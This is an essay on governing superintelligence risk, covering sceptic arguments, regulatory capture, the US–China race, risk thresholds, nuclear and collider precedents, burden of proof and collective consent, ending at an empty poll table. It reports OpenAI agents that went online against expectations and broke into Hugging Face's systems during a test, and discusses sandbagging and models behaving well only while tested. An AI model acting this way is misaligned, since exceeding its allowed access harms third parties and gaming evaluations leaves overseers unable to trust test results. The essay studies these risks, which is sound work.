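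A speculative risk can still be large, though. Astronomers could wait for better measurements of an asteroid because watching it does not bring it closer. But AI companies learn how more powerful systems behave partly by building them, so the research that would show whether the danger is real could also cause the harm. The principle about freedom has a similar difficulty, because a company that goes ahead exposes other people to danger based on its own controversial belief that it can keep control. A liberal state may restrict one person to protect another, and the dispute is over how much evidence of danger it needs first.

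### How the predictions held up in 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reviewed their own predictions in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, and several no longer held. They had assumed that a badly behaved system would fail tests in unimportant settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents did misbehave in a test, but they harmed another company while the test was still running. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. In 2025 they thought that automated tools for finding security flaws tended to favour defenders, but they now think it plausible that AI agents will upset that balance.

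They had also predicted that agents that single-mindedly pursue one measure of success would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, which seems half right. The agents at OpenAI were ineffective at cheating, but they still broke into another company's systems.

Their prediction of slow adoption has proved more accurate. OpenAI has published solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics, yet mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. Its columnist, for example, still cannot get a bank's chatbot to sort out a funds transfer. But slow adoption offers little protection against a danger that arises inside a developer's data centre.

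Kapoor and Narayanan also see support for their view in the fact that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people hear only about agents that fail to hide their misbehaviour. Even OpenAI was slow to understand what these agents were doing.

The predictions that matter most for extinction remain untested. Narayanan said in his lecture that the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, which Hubinger and Amodei fear. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, lists one from August 2026 with early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Amodei thinks AI's help in building its successors is already speeding up progress.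 The framework thus describes a future without such a discontinuity well, but a government can't use it to predict whether one will come.

The economist Daron Acemoglu is sceptical for a different reason. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he blames the incidents on training that rewards high scores on narrow measures, and sees no compelling evidence that models will escape control "if they are better trained and monitored". But his argument gives no assurance that models will stay under control if companies in a race do not train and monitor them better.

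Sceptics also point to earlier warnings that did not come true. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, recalls in an article for Blaze Media (2026) that OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director. The company said it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 looks primitive today and caused no disaster, so it is fair to ask for better evidence next time. But those dangers were far less serious than extinction, and the mistake did little harm because OpenAI released the full model later that year.

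If the argument from speculation succeeds, it defeats the case for a ban, and probably also the case for requiring companies to get permission before they train a model, but it leaves room for milder public control. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how companies manage safety. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, dismisses the takeover scenario as science fiction but recommends that independent experts test and approve the more powerful systems.

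### Rules that favour the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November proposals. Regulation can serve large companies by burdening their smaller competitors more. If a licence costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of it on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million spends half.

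Legislators can exempt small companies. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but that start-ups deny that this frees them from extra costs. He wants laws to require data on whether they work, and to expire unless legislators renew them. Expiry dates would help remove useless rules, but they are riskier for a rule against catastrophe, because a deadlocked legislature could let the protection lapse without deciding to.

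Libertarians would go further. *Radical Optionality* describes Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", in which governments only enforce existing laws and help the industry set voluntary standards. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that even honest officials are likely to make overly restrictive rules, because people tend to blame regulators more for harm they permitted than for benefits they prevented. It also says no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment. The Sanders and Sobel bills have weakened that claim, although neither is likely to pass.

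Suspicion of the companies is reasonable, but people who oppose a slowdown can have a financial motive too. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) compared industry leaders who asked for regulation to people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, promised Trump in September that a slowdown would not happen. If a financial motive were enough to refute the companies' position, it would also refute Huang's.

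A better response to regulatory capture is to keep the companies from writing the rules. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluations but opposes limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Lazar and his co-authors also did not want to leave the companies alone, and they asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating such systems.

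Regulatory capture is therefore mainly an objection to licensing, because a licence helps its holder by keeping competitors out. It is a weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would stop the largest companies from building the product they are racing to build.

### The race with China

Trump told the United Nations on September 22, 2026 that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He also repeated his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). The argument behind his refusal is that AI will determine which country is the most powerful, and American rules would slow only American companies and let China overtake them. He weakened this argument by adding that the United States leads China "by a lot", since a country with a long lead can slow down somewhat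 and stay ahead. His supporters would have a stronger case if they argued that the lead is only a few months.

It is less clear why a delay of a few months would matter so much. The usual answer is that the first company with a self-improving model would pull permanently ahead. Mint's columnist doubts this, because the leading companies have kept overtaking one another and can hire each other's staff. If the answer is right, the winner would have a system that improves faster than its makers can follow, which is the kind they are least likely to control. If Narayanan and Kapoor are instead right that AI spreads over decades, a few months' delay at the start should do a country little harm. It is therefore hard to reject restraint on the grounds that AI is a normal technology and also on the grounds that the first company to succeed will gain a permanent lead.

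AI could still give a country a large military advantage without escaping anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Mythos has already shown how well a model can break into government systems. The possibility of such an advantage is the strongest support for the rivalry argument. It is a good reason not to fall far behind China, but a much weaker reason to develop AI as fast as possible.

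The argument weakens the case for any restraint that one country adopts alone, whether a ban or a licence, but not for one that China shares. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concludes that the United States should pause and try to negotiate a shared restraint. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected international control, calling it an attempt to "construct a globalist scheme". Earlier that day the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Czerniawski fears that foreign governments, which the American constitution does not bind, would use such an agreement to limit what AI systems may say. That is a reason to keep speech out of a treaty, and a treaty can limit how companies train powerful models without regulating speech.

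### A state that can halt or direct AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect government control over AI to grow once it starts, as they explain in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). A government that wants to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands may begin by restricting a few models. Other developers match those models within months, so the government then has to restrict models that anyone can download, and after that to license releases in general. Each new technology with dangerous uses would bring the same demands.

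People who hold this view cite encryption as a precedent. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking now depends on encryption. The precedent shows that officials can badly misjudge a technology, but also that they can correct the mistake, which nobody could do after an extinction.

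AI adds a danger that encryption did not. A government that wants to spy on all its citizens, or to fire on them, has always needed many people to do the work, and some of them refuse. AI systems that did the work would remove that protection. If officials could also close any AI company, few companies would dare to refuse them such systems.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 shows that this is a practical worry. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, the company would not sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, objected that a supplier wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain threat", which would have forced Amazon, Google, Nvidia and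 others to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled in its favour, calling the Pentagon's actions "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

Michael had a point, since an army cannot have a supplier overruling it during a battle. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company, and it did make a deal with OpenAI that allows "all lawful purposes". The label went much further than ending a contract, because the government used a power meant to keep military supplies secure to punish a company for refusing its terms. An official who could withhold a safety licence would have another way to punish companies for such a refusal.

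But the Pentagon did this without any licensing law. In June the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, again without a law written for the purpose. Trump told the United Nations that law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary. So American officials already have a good deal of power over AI companies. LawAI, a legal research institute, assumes that some government oversight of such a powerful technology is inevitable. If so, a statute with published standards and a right of appeal could leave officials less room for abuse than they have now.

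Legislators can also divide the power. An independent body with no part in government purchasing could judge whether a model is dangerous, courts could review its decisions, and individual states could keep their own laws. Dividing the power carries risks, as with the unilateralist's curse. A single body can block a safe model if all must approve it, or keep a dangerous project going if all must agree to stop it. The courts' role in the Pentagon case is encouraging, but Anthropic was unusually strong. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the administration's AI plan, thinks Trump backs down from opponents who can retaliate. A smaller company might have given in before a judge could rule.

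Reason proposes training AI systems to respect liberty, as an alternative to relying on companies or governments. This would require developers to reliably choose a system's values. They cannot yet do this for superintelligence, which is much of why people want a veto.

The fear of state power counts most against the idea that one government's permission is enough, and it supports the view that no single company or state should decide alone. A ban that also covers government laboratories, as ControlAI's draft does, partly answers the objection because officials would not get the system either. However, they would still need strong powers to enforce the ban.

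### Resilience instead of a veto

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down large shopping sites. People responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. To guard against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor want DNA manufacturers to screen their orders, which would help whether or not a criminal had used AI.

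Relying on resilience is sensible for attacks that do limited damage, and screening can prevent some very large ones. But people improved the internet's defences after worms had struck, and nobody could learn from an extinction that way. Defences against known dangers may also fail against a superintelligence that finds a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience, so a government that relied on it today would depend on defences that mostly do not exist.

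They also acknowledge that making powerful models widely available, which keeps any one party from controlling them, could make a superintelligence harder to contain. For now they cautiously favour wide availability, and advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But a government could change course quickly only if it already had the legal power to stop a dangerous project, and they are reluctant to give it that power.

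## How small the risk would have to be, and who must prove it

Anyone with the power to stop a dangerous project, whether a company's board or a government, has to decide how much danger is too much. Regulators in other fields do this by setting a risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm that a rule allows.

### Thresholds for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses two benchmarks for reactors. Damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years. American and European regulators want any failure that would cause a catastrophic airliner crash to be "extremely improbable", which they put at about one in a billion per hour of flight.

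Other rules lower the allowed probability as the number of possible deaths rises. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 5,000 a year. A Dutch guideline for chemical plants cuts the allowed frequency to a hundredth for each tenfold increase in deaths. It allows an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, one with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years, and one with at least 1,000 once in a billion years.

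Neither Britain nor the Netherlands wrote its rule with extinction in mind, and the two rules give very different limits when extended to eight billion deaths. If the British limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes about one in 800 billion a year. The Dutch curve gives about one in 6 × 10^22 a year, which is 80 billion times stricter.

People who care about future generations may favour the steeper curve, because extinction destroys more than the lives of those now alive. But some natural risks already exceed the limits set by both curves. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. A technology that removed such dangers might be worth more risk than either curve allows. Engineers can work out a reactor's risk partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but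 no such records exist for superintelligence.

This disagreement matters little if the risk is as high as Hubinger thinks. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, a hundred times the American benchmark for core damage at a nuclear reactor, which may not kill anyone.

For AI itself, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested a limit of about one in 100 million a year on the risk of extinction. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies state how much risk is too much, but make most decisions with capability thresholds, such as whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but someone still has to make the hardest estimate, which is how much risk each capability brings.

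### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

Some readers took this as his estimate of the danger. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he distinguished the risk he would accept from the risk he expected, although the two numbers happened to match. He estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. By September 2026 he had become much more worried. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right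 about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself had been wrong. A person can become more worried about a danger in this way without changing how much of it they would accept.

Häggström discusses a broader version of the parameter, in which the reward is AI's help against other threats to humanity, so someone might accept more risk than they would to learn what came before the Big Bang. He declines to name his own figure, but writes that it is far above 10^-30 and far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

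If a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, a 2% risk means 160 million. Both numbers are averages over two possible outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which nobody does. Häggström distrusts such averages when the probabilities are tiny, but 2% is not tiny, and people take a 2% risk of death very seriously in ordinary life.

Häggström's best objection is that the gamble would be repeated. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it would seem to be acceptable for the next, and for each rival's models too. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98^n, so the chance of extinction passes 50% at the 35th release. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

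The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the risks of separate releases are independent. If the safety of every release depends on the same unknown fact, such as whether a training method works on very capable systems, surviving the first few is some evidence that the rest are safe, and the total risk rises more slowly. But later models are also more capable, so the risk of each may rise. Either way, a threshold has to cover all the models from all the companies together, or each company can stay within its limit while the total risk becomes intolerable.

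### What experts estimate

To apply a threshold, a regulator also needs an estimate of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Three newer surveys asked different people about different harms: the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

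| Who answered | Harm | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5% to 95% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, May and June 2026 | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if AI advances slowly, 10% if rapidly |
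| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, within five years | Mean 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities |

The last row covers a much smaller harm than the others, because a costly enough failure would count even if nobody died. The safety leaders' figure is high partly because people who think the danger is small rarely go into AI safety. A critic commenting on that survey added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views. Another commenter cited a forecasting tournament in which estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from under one in a million to 37%, even without the most extreme 5% at each end.

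*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question as the 2023 survey. The models learned from what people have written, so their answer probably reflects the human debate rather than adding separate evidence.

The median of such scattered guesses is not a measurement, but a regulator who rejects these estimates has no better ones to use. The estimates are also not close to any threshold. Even the panel's 2%, spread over the rest of the century, is about one in 3,700 a year. That is a higher risk than Britain tolerates for an accident that kills 50 people, and the panel was asked about the deaths of at least 800 million.

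### The calculation before the first nuclear test

Scientists have twice had to decide whether an experiment might destroy the world. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would burn through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the research. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and the work continued.

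Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a report. They found that, at any temperature, the hot air would lose more energy as radiation than fusion would add, so the reaction would die out. They still concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Häggström presents the Trinity test of July 1945 as having gone ahead despite that sentence. But the report dates from August 1946, so it is uncertain evidence of how confident the physicists were before the test. His wider point holds, because the people who approved the test relied on theory that nobody outside the secret project could check.

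The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any such probability and said ignition was impossible. If Buck was right, Compton was willing to accept up to about 7,000 expected deaths, in a world of about 2.3 billion people. The physicist Max Tegmark has since urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI.

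Ord and colleagues cite the Castle Bravo test of 1954 as a case where bomb designers were wrong. The bomb was supposed to yield 4 to 8 megatons but yielded 15, because the designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers knew the stakes were high and understood the underlying theory, but they still applied it wrongly.

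Häggström finds OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 eerily similar to the ignition report. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, but that "further research is needed". It had already decided to release the model. The physicists were in a better position, though, because they could calculate from a theory of how hot gas behaves, while OpenAI had only its test results.

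### The colliders and the lawsuits

The second case is particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, which opened in 2000, might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into strangelets. They also feared that a collision might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

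Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar and stronger collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. But a dangerous particle made by a cosmic ray would usually fly off too fast to do harm, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to react with the Earth. Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide in open space. Any strangelets these collisions made would slow down and end up in new stars, which would explode. Since astronomers see few such explosions, the risk from RHIC had to be below two in a billion a year.

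In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that the Earth's survival showed RHIC was safe. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, even in a universe where most planets are destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected the argument with data on when planets form, and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion a year. The conclusion that RHIC was safe was still supported, but by then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of an argument whose flaw the experts had missed.

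The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised a new fear, that it would create black holes. Giddings and Mangano answered with three arguments in 2008. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

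Walter Wagner, who had also gone to court over RHIC, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to halt American participation in the LHC until its safety was reviewed further. The judge dismissed the case that September because the American share of the project was too small for the environmental law they relied on to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, but because a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue. The European Court of Human Rights refused to issue an urgent order stopping the collider. Germany's constitutional court also rejected a complaint, reasoning that the complainant had to show how the experiments could destroy the Earth, however great the alleged harm.

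So the American judges never had to decide whether the physics was sound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) explains why that would have been hard. Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40, but the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than 10^-40.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues put this point in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can only give P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The total also includes the cases where it is not:

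P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

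One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The strangelet analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

If a risk estimate of 10% is mistaken, the true risk could be much lower or much higher, and a small chance of error hardly changes the estimate. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that harmless, because nobody has a plausible mechanism by which a pencil destroys the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it.

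The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument does not make an activity dangerous if the chance of catastrophe would be one in a billion even without the argument. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to put this probability below 0.15% without good reasons, but a physicist who found the feared mechanisms absurd from the start could disagree.

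The two sides of the AI debate disagree mainly about how likely catastrophe is if the safety argument is flawed. If someone thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone unless there is a sound argument to the contrary, a safety argument with a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed still leaves a risk of at least one in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths. Reducing the risk to one in a million would require an argument with less than a one-in-100,000 chance of being flawed, far below the error rate of ordinary published science. Someone who already puts the risk at one in a million doesn't need a safety argument to reach that level.

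### What a developer could prove now

Developers mostly rely on tests before release. In the version of its safety framework that Häggström examines, OpenAI tested how well models could hack, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuade people and act on their own. It rated each of these four abilities from low to critical, and the model's overall rating was the highest of the four.

Testing alone cannot show that an AI model is anywhere near as safe as other industries require. To be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below one in a million per use, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Aircraft makers avoid running that many trials by calculating the risk from the known failure rates of components and how they work together. AI models have no comparable components, and users keep discovering abilities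 in them months after release.

The trials may also mislead, because a model that can tell when it is being tested might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only until the test is over. The results are then trustworthy only if the model is honest, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish. Häggström notes that OpenAI's 2025 revision of the framework listed sandbagging among the problems OpenAI was still learning to test for. Testing can also be dangerous, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed.

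The most convincing evidence of safety a developer can offer today is that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated Mythos's risk as low partly because of such limits. This evidence is reasonable because tests can reveal a lack of skill, provided the model performs as well as it can. But it stops applying as models improve, and nobody could use it for superintelligence, which is by definition capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

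Ord and colleagues suggest ways to make a safety argument more reliable, and these would also work for AI. Independent teams can repeat the analysis. One team can assess the risk as objectively as possible while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and the two can then criticise each other's work. Separate arguments can support each other, as with the black holes, provided that they do not share an assumption. And a good theory of rare disasters should also predict smaller, more common failures, which people can count to test the theory. OpenAI, for example, expected its agents to stay off the internet and out of contact with one another, but they went online and communicated. Any safety argument built on that expectation would have failed this test before more depended on it.

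### Who carries the burden of proof

Häggström wants developers to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it. A reader of his blog asked him to meet a similar standard by producing a calculation behind his own double-digit estimate of the risk. Häggström replied that he could easily improvise one, but that it would only be decoration, because nobody understands a world with superintelligence well enough to model it. He warned the reader not to conclude from this that the risk was low.

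The refusal is honest but a little uncomfortable, since he asks companies for a demonstration that he thinks nobody can give for the opposite claim. The difference is justified because one kind of mistake would do more harm than the other. Even if superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies in a year, delaying it unnecessarily for a year would lead to at most about 62 million deaths, while one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. These figures leave out future generations and the extra years that survivors might gain. On this count, a critic needs only a good reason to think that a year's work would cut the risk by one percentage point, not proof that disaster is likely. If the work would achieve nothing, or the risk is far below 1%, the comparison favors going ahead without the delay.

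The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows the danger of demanding too much proof from critics. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers including Roger Boisjoly warned that cold might make the rubber seals in its rockets fail. They could not prove it, managers overruled them, and seven people died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and that decision-makers often have to act on rough and contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper's principle is that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before they take a warning seriously. Applying this to every invented catastrophe, however improbable, could lead to absurd results, but AI researchers give probabilities of catastrophe that are far from tiny.

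More evidence could narrow the dispute if both sides said in advance what would change their minds. A company could publish predictions of how its next model will behave under pressure, and outsiders could check them. Critics should lower their estimate of the risk if the predictions keep proving right as models become more capable, and developers should raise theirs if the results keep surprising them. Such tests would not settle how a superintelligence would behave, because it would be more capable than any system tested before it.

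Until then, the law decides who bears the burden of proof. A company that wants to run a reactor or sell an airliner must first satisfy a regulator, so uncertainty counts against the company. Wagner and Sancho, who opposed the LHC, had to go to court, where they bore the burden instead. Without a rule that requires permission, opponents of a training run would be in the same position.

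## Who could accept the risk on everyone's behalf

A rule that requires permission works only if someone is entitled to give it. In medicine, that person is the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a patient with no medical training can veto a treatment that many expert physicians recommend.

Sven Ove Hansson doubts that this can work for technologies that affect whole populations. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) argues that the paralysis problem arises here too, because giving everybody a veto over risks would create "a society of stalemates". But people cannot opt out without a veto, so, according to Häggström, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call any weaker procedure informed consent. Either any one of eight billion people can stop superintelligence, or some people will face the risk without having agreed to it.

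Opponents of superintelligence might welcome the veto, since society would carry on without the technology. But a dying patient could also claim a veto, arguing that a ban exposes him to a risk that superintelligence would remove. The opponents could reply that they are not imposing his illness on him. That seems right, but it depends on who is responsible for which risks, and we can't determine that by counting vetoes.

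### Collective consent

Some philosophers defend a middle course called collective informed consent. People keep a veto over some decisions, and their influence over the rest depends on how much they have at stake. Extinction puts everyone's life at stake, so the votes should be roughly equal. An OpenAI shareholder would have little more say than a nurse in Lagos, and Americans would have about 4% of the votes, in line with their share of the world's population. The weighting becomes contentious if it counts years of life, because a child has more years to lose than an 80-year-old, while a patient with months to live may have the most to gain from taking the risk.

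Wong notes in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that it is disputed whether a group's agreement is real consent. When a group decides by vote, those who lose have still not agreed. It may be more accurate to say that the group has authorised the risk, and to ask what would make that authorisation legitimate.

Wong studied this question for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming, which would also affect everyone. He distinguishes three models of consent:

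- Explicit consent means that people actually agree. Nobody could collect eight billion informed agreements, and future generations cannot give theirs.
- Implied consent means inferring agreement from what people do in similar situations, such as buying products that carry a comparable risk.
- Hypothetical consent means working out what people would agree to under fair conditions. It is the easiest to obtain, but it is unclear why an agreement that nobody made should bind anyone.

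Using a chatbot is poor evidence that someone accepts a risk of extinction, though a company might claim implied consent because more than a billion people use AI. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that 78% of daily users in an American survey supported pausing or slowing AI development, compared with 72% of everyone asked.

Wong argues that the model people choose depends on their idea of democracy. Someone who thinks citizens should take part directly in decisions will want explicit consent, while someone who trusts elected representatives may accept less. The choice of institution therefore matters as much as the choice of model.

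### A national legislature

Congress has the clearest power over most frontier developers, but about 96% of humanity has no vote in American elections. Children in the United States and most immigrants there who are not citizens can't vote either. Other legislatures have the same defect, and most have no frontier developer to regulate.

A national legislature does not represent people abroad, which matters much more when it permits the risk than when it forbids it. A ban would deprive people abroad of a possible benefit, but Americans do not normally need foreigners' permission to refrain from endangering them. A country can therefore have the authority to stop its companies from creating the risk, but not to accept that risk for the world.

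### An international body

An international body could include almost every country, but it would represent governments, so people whose governments do not answer to them would be represented in name only. People can also be represented very unequally. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each have one vote.

The Security Council has more power, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, has a veto. Any of the five could block a project that needed the Council's approval, and the United States or China could veto an order for its own companies to stop.

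### A referendum

In 1978 Austrians voted, by a majority of less than 1%, against opening a completed nuclear power station, and it never opened. A referendum can stop a technology even after somebody has paid for it. But an accident might also have harmed people across the border in Czechoslovakia, who had no vote.

A worldwide referendum would fix that, although nobody has ever held one. It would still leave out children, who are nearly a third of humanity, and everyone not yet born. Voters in dictatorships could not campaign freely. If a bare majority were enough, just over half of the voters could risk the lives of the rest, which is a reason to require much more than 50%.

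Hansson also objects that people asked to say yes or no to a finished proposal have no part in developing alternatives. A ballot on superintelligence might leave out an option many would prefer, such as medical AI that stays under human control.

### A citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Its members have time to learn, and they do not need to win elections or raise money. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, so the assembly could shape the proposal before voters decided on it. In 2021 organisers brought together a Global Assembly of 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change, but no government had to follow its advice.

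An assembly leaves out nearly everybody, and it can claim to speak for them only because its members are drawn by lottery. A random draw of 100 people from all of humanity would include about four Americans. A group making up 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, would have a 37% chance of having no member (0.99^100). With 500 members, that chance falls below 1%. Whoever chooses the experts and writes the questions also has a great deal of influence. An assembly therefore seems better suited to drafting a proposal than to accepting a risk of death on behalf of people who never chose its members.

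In 2016 Sam Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that this never happened and says the public would probably end the whole endeavour if it had a vote.

### What people say in polls

The polls only partly support that prediction. The broadest American survey on superintelligence, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), was done for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested several policies against one another. Outside the United States, irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes a six-country poll by Public First for Politico, and LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports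 a British poll by Opinium.

| Source | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
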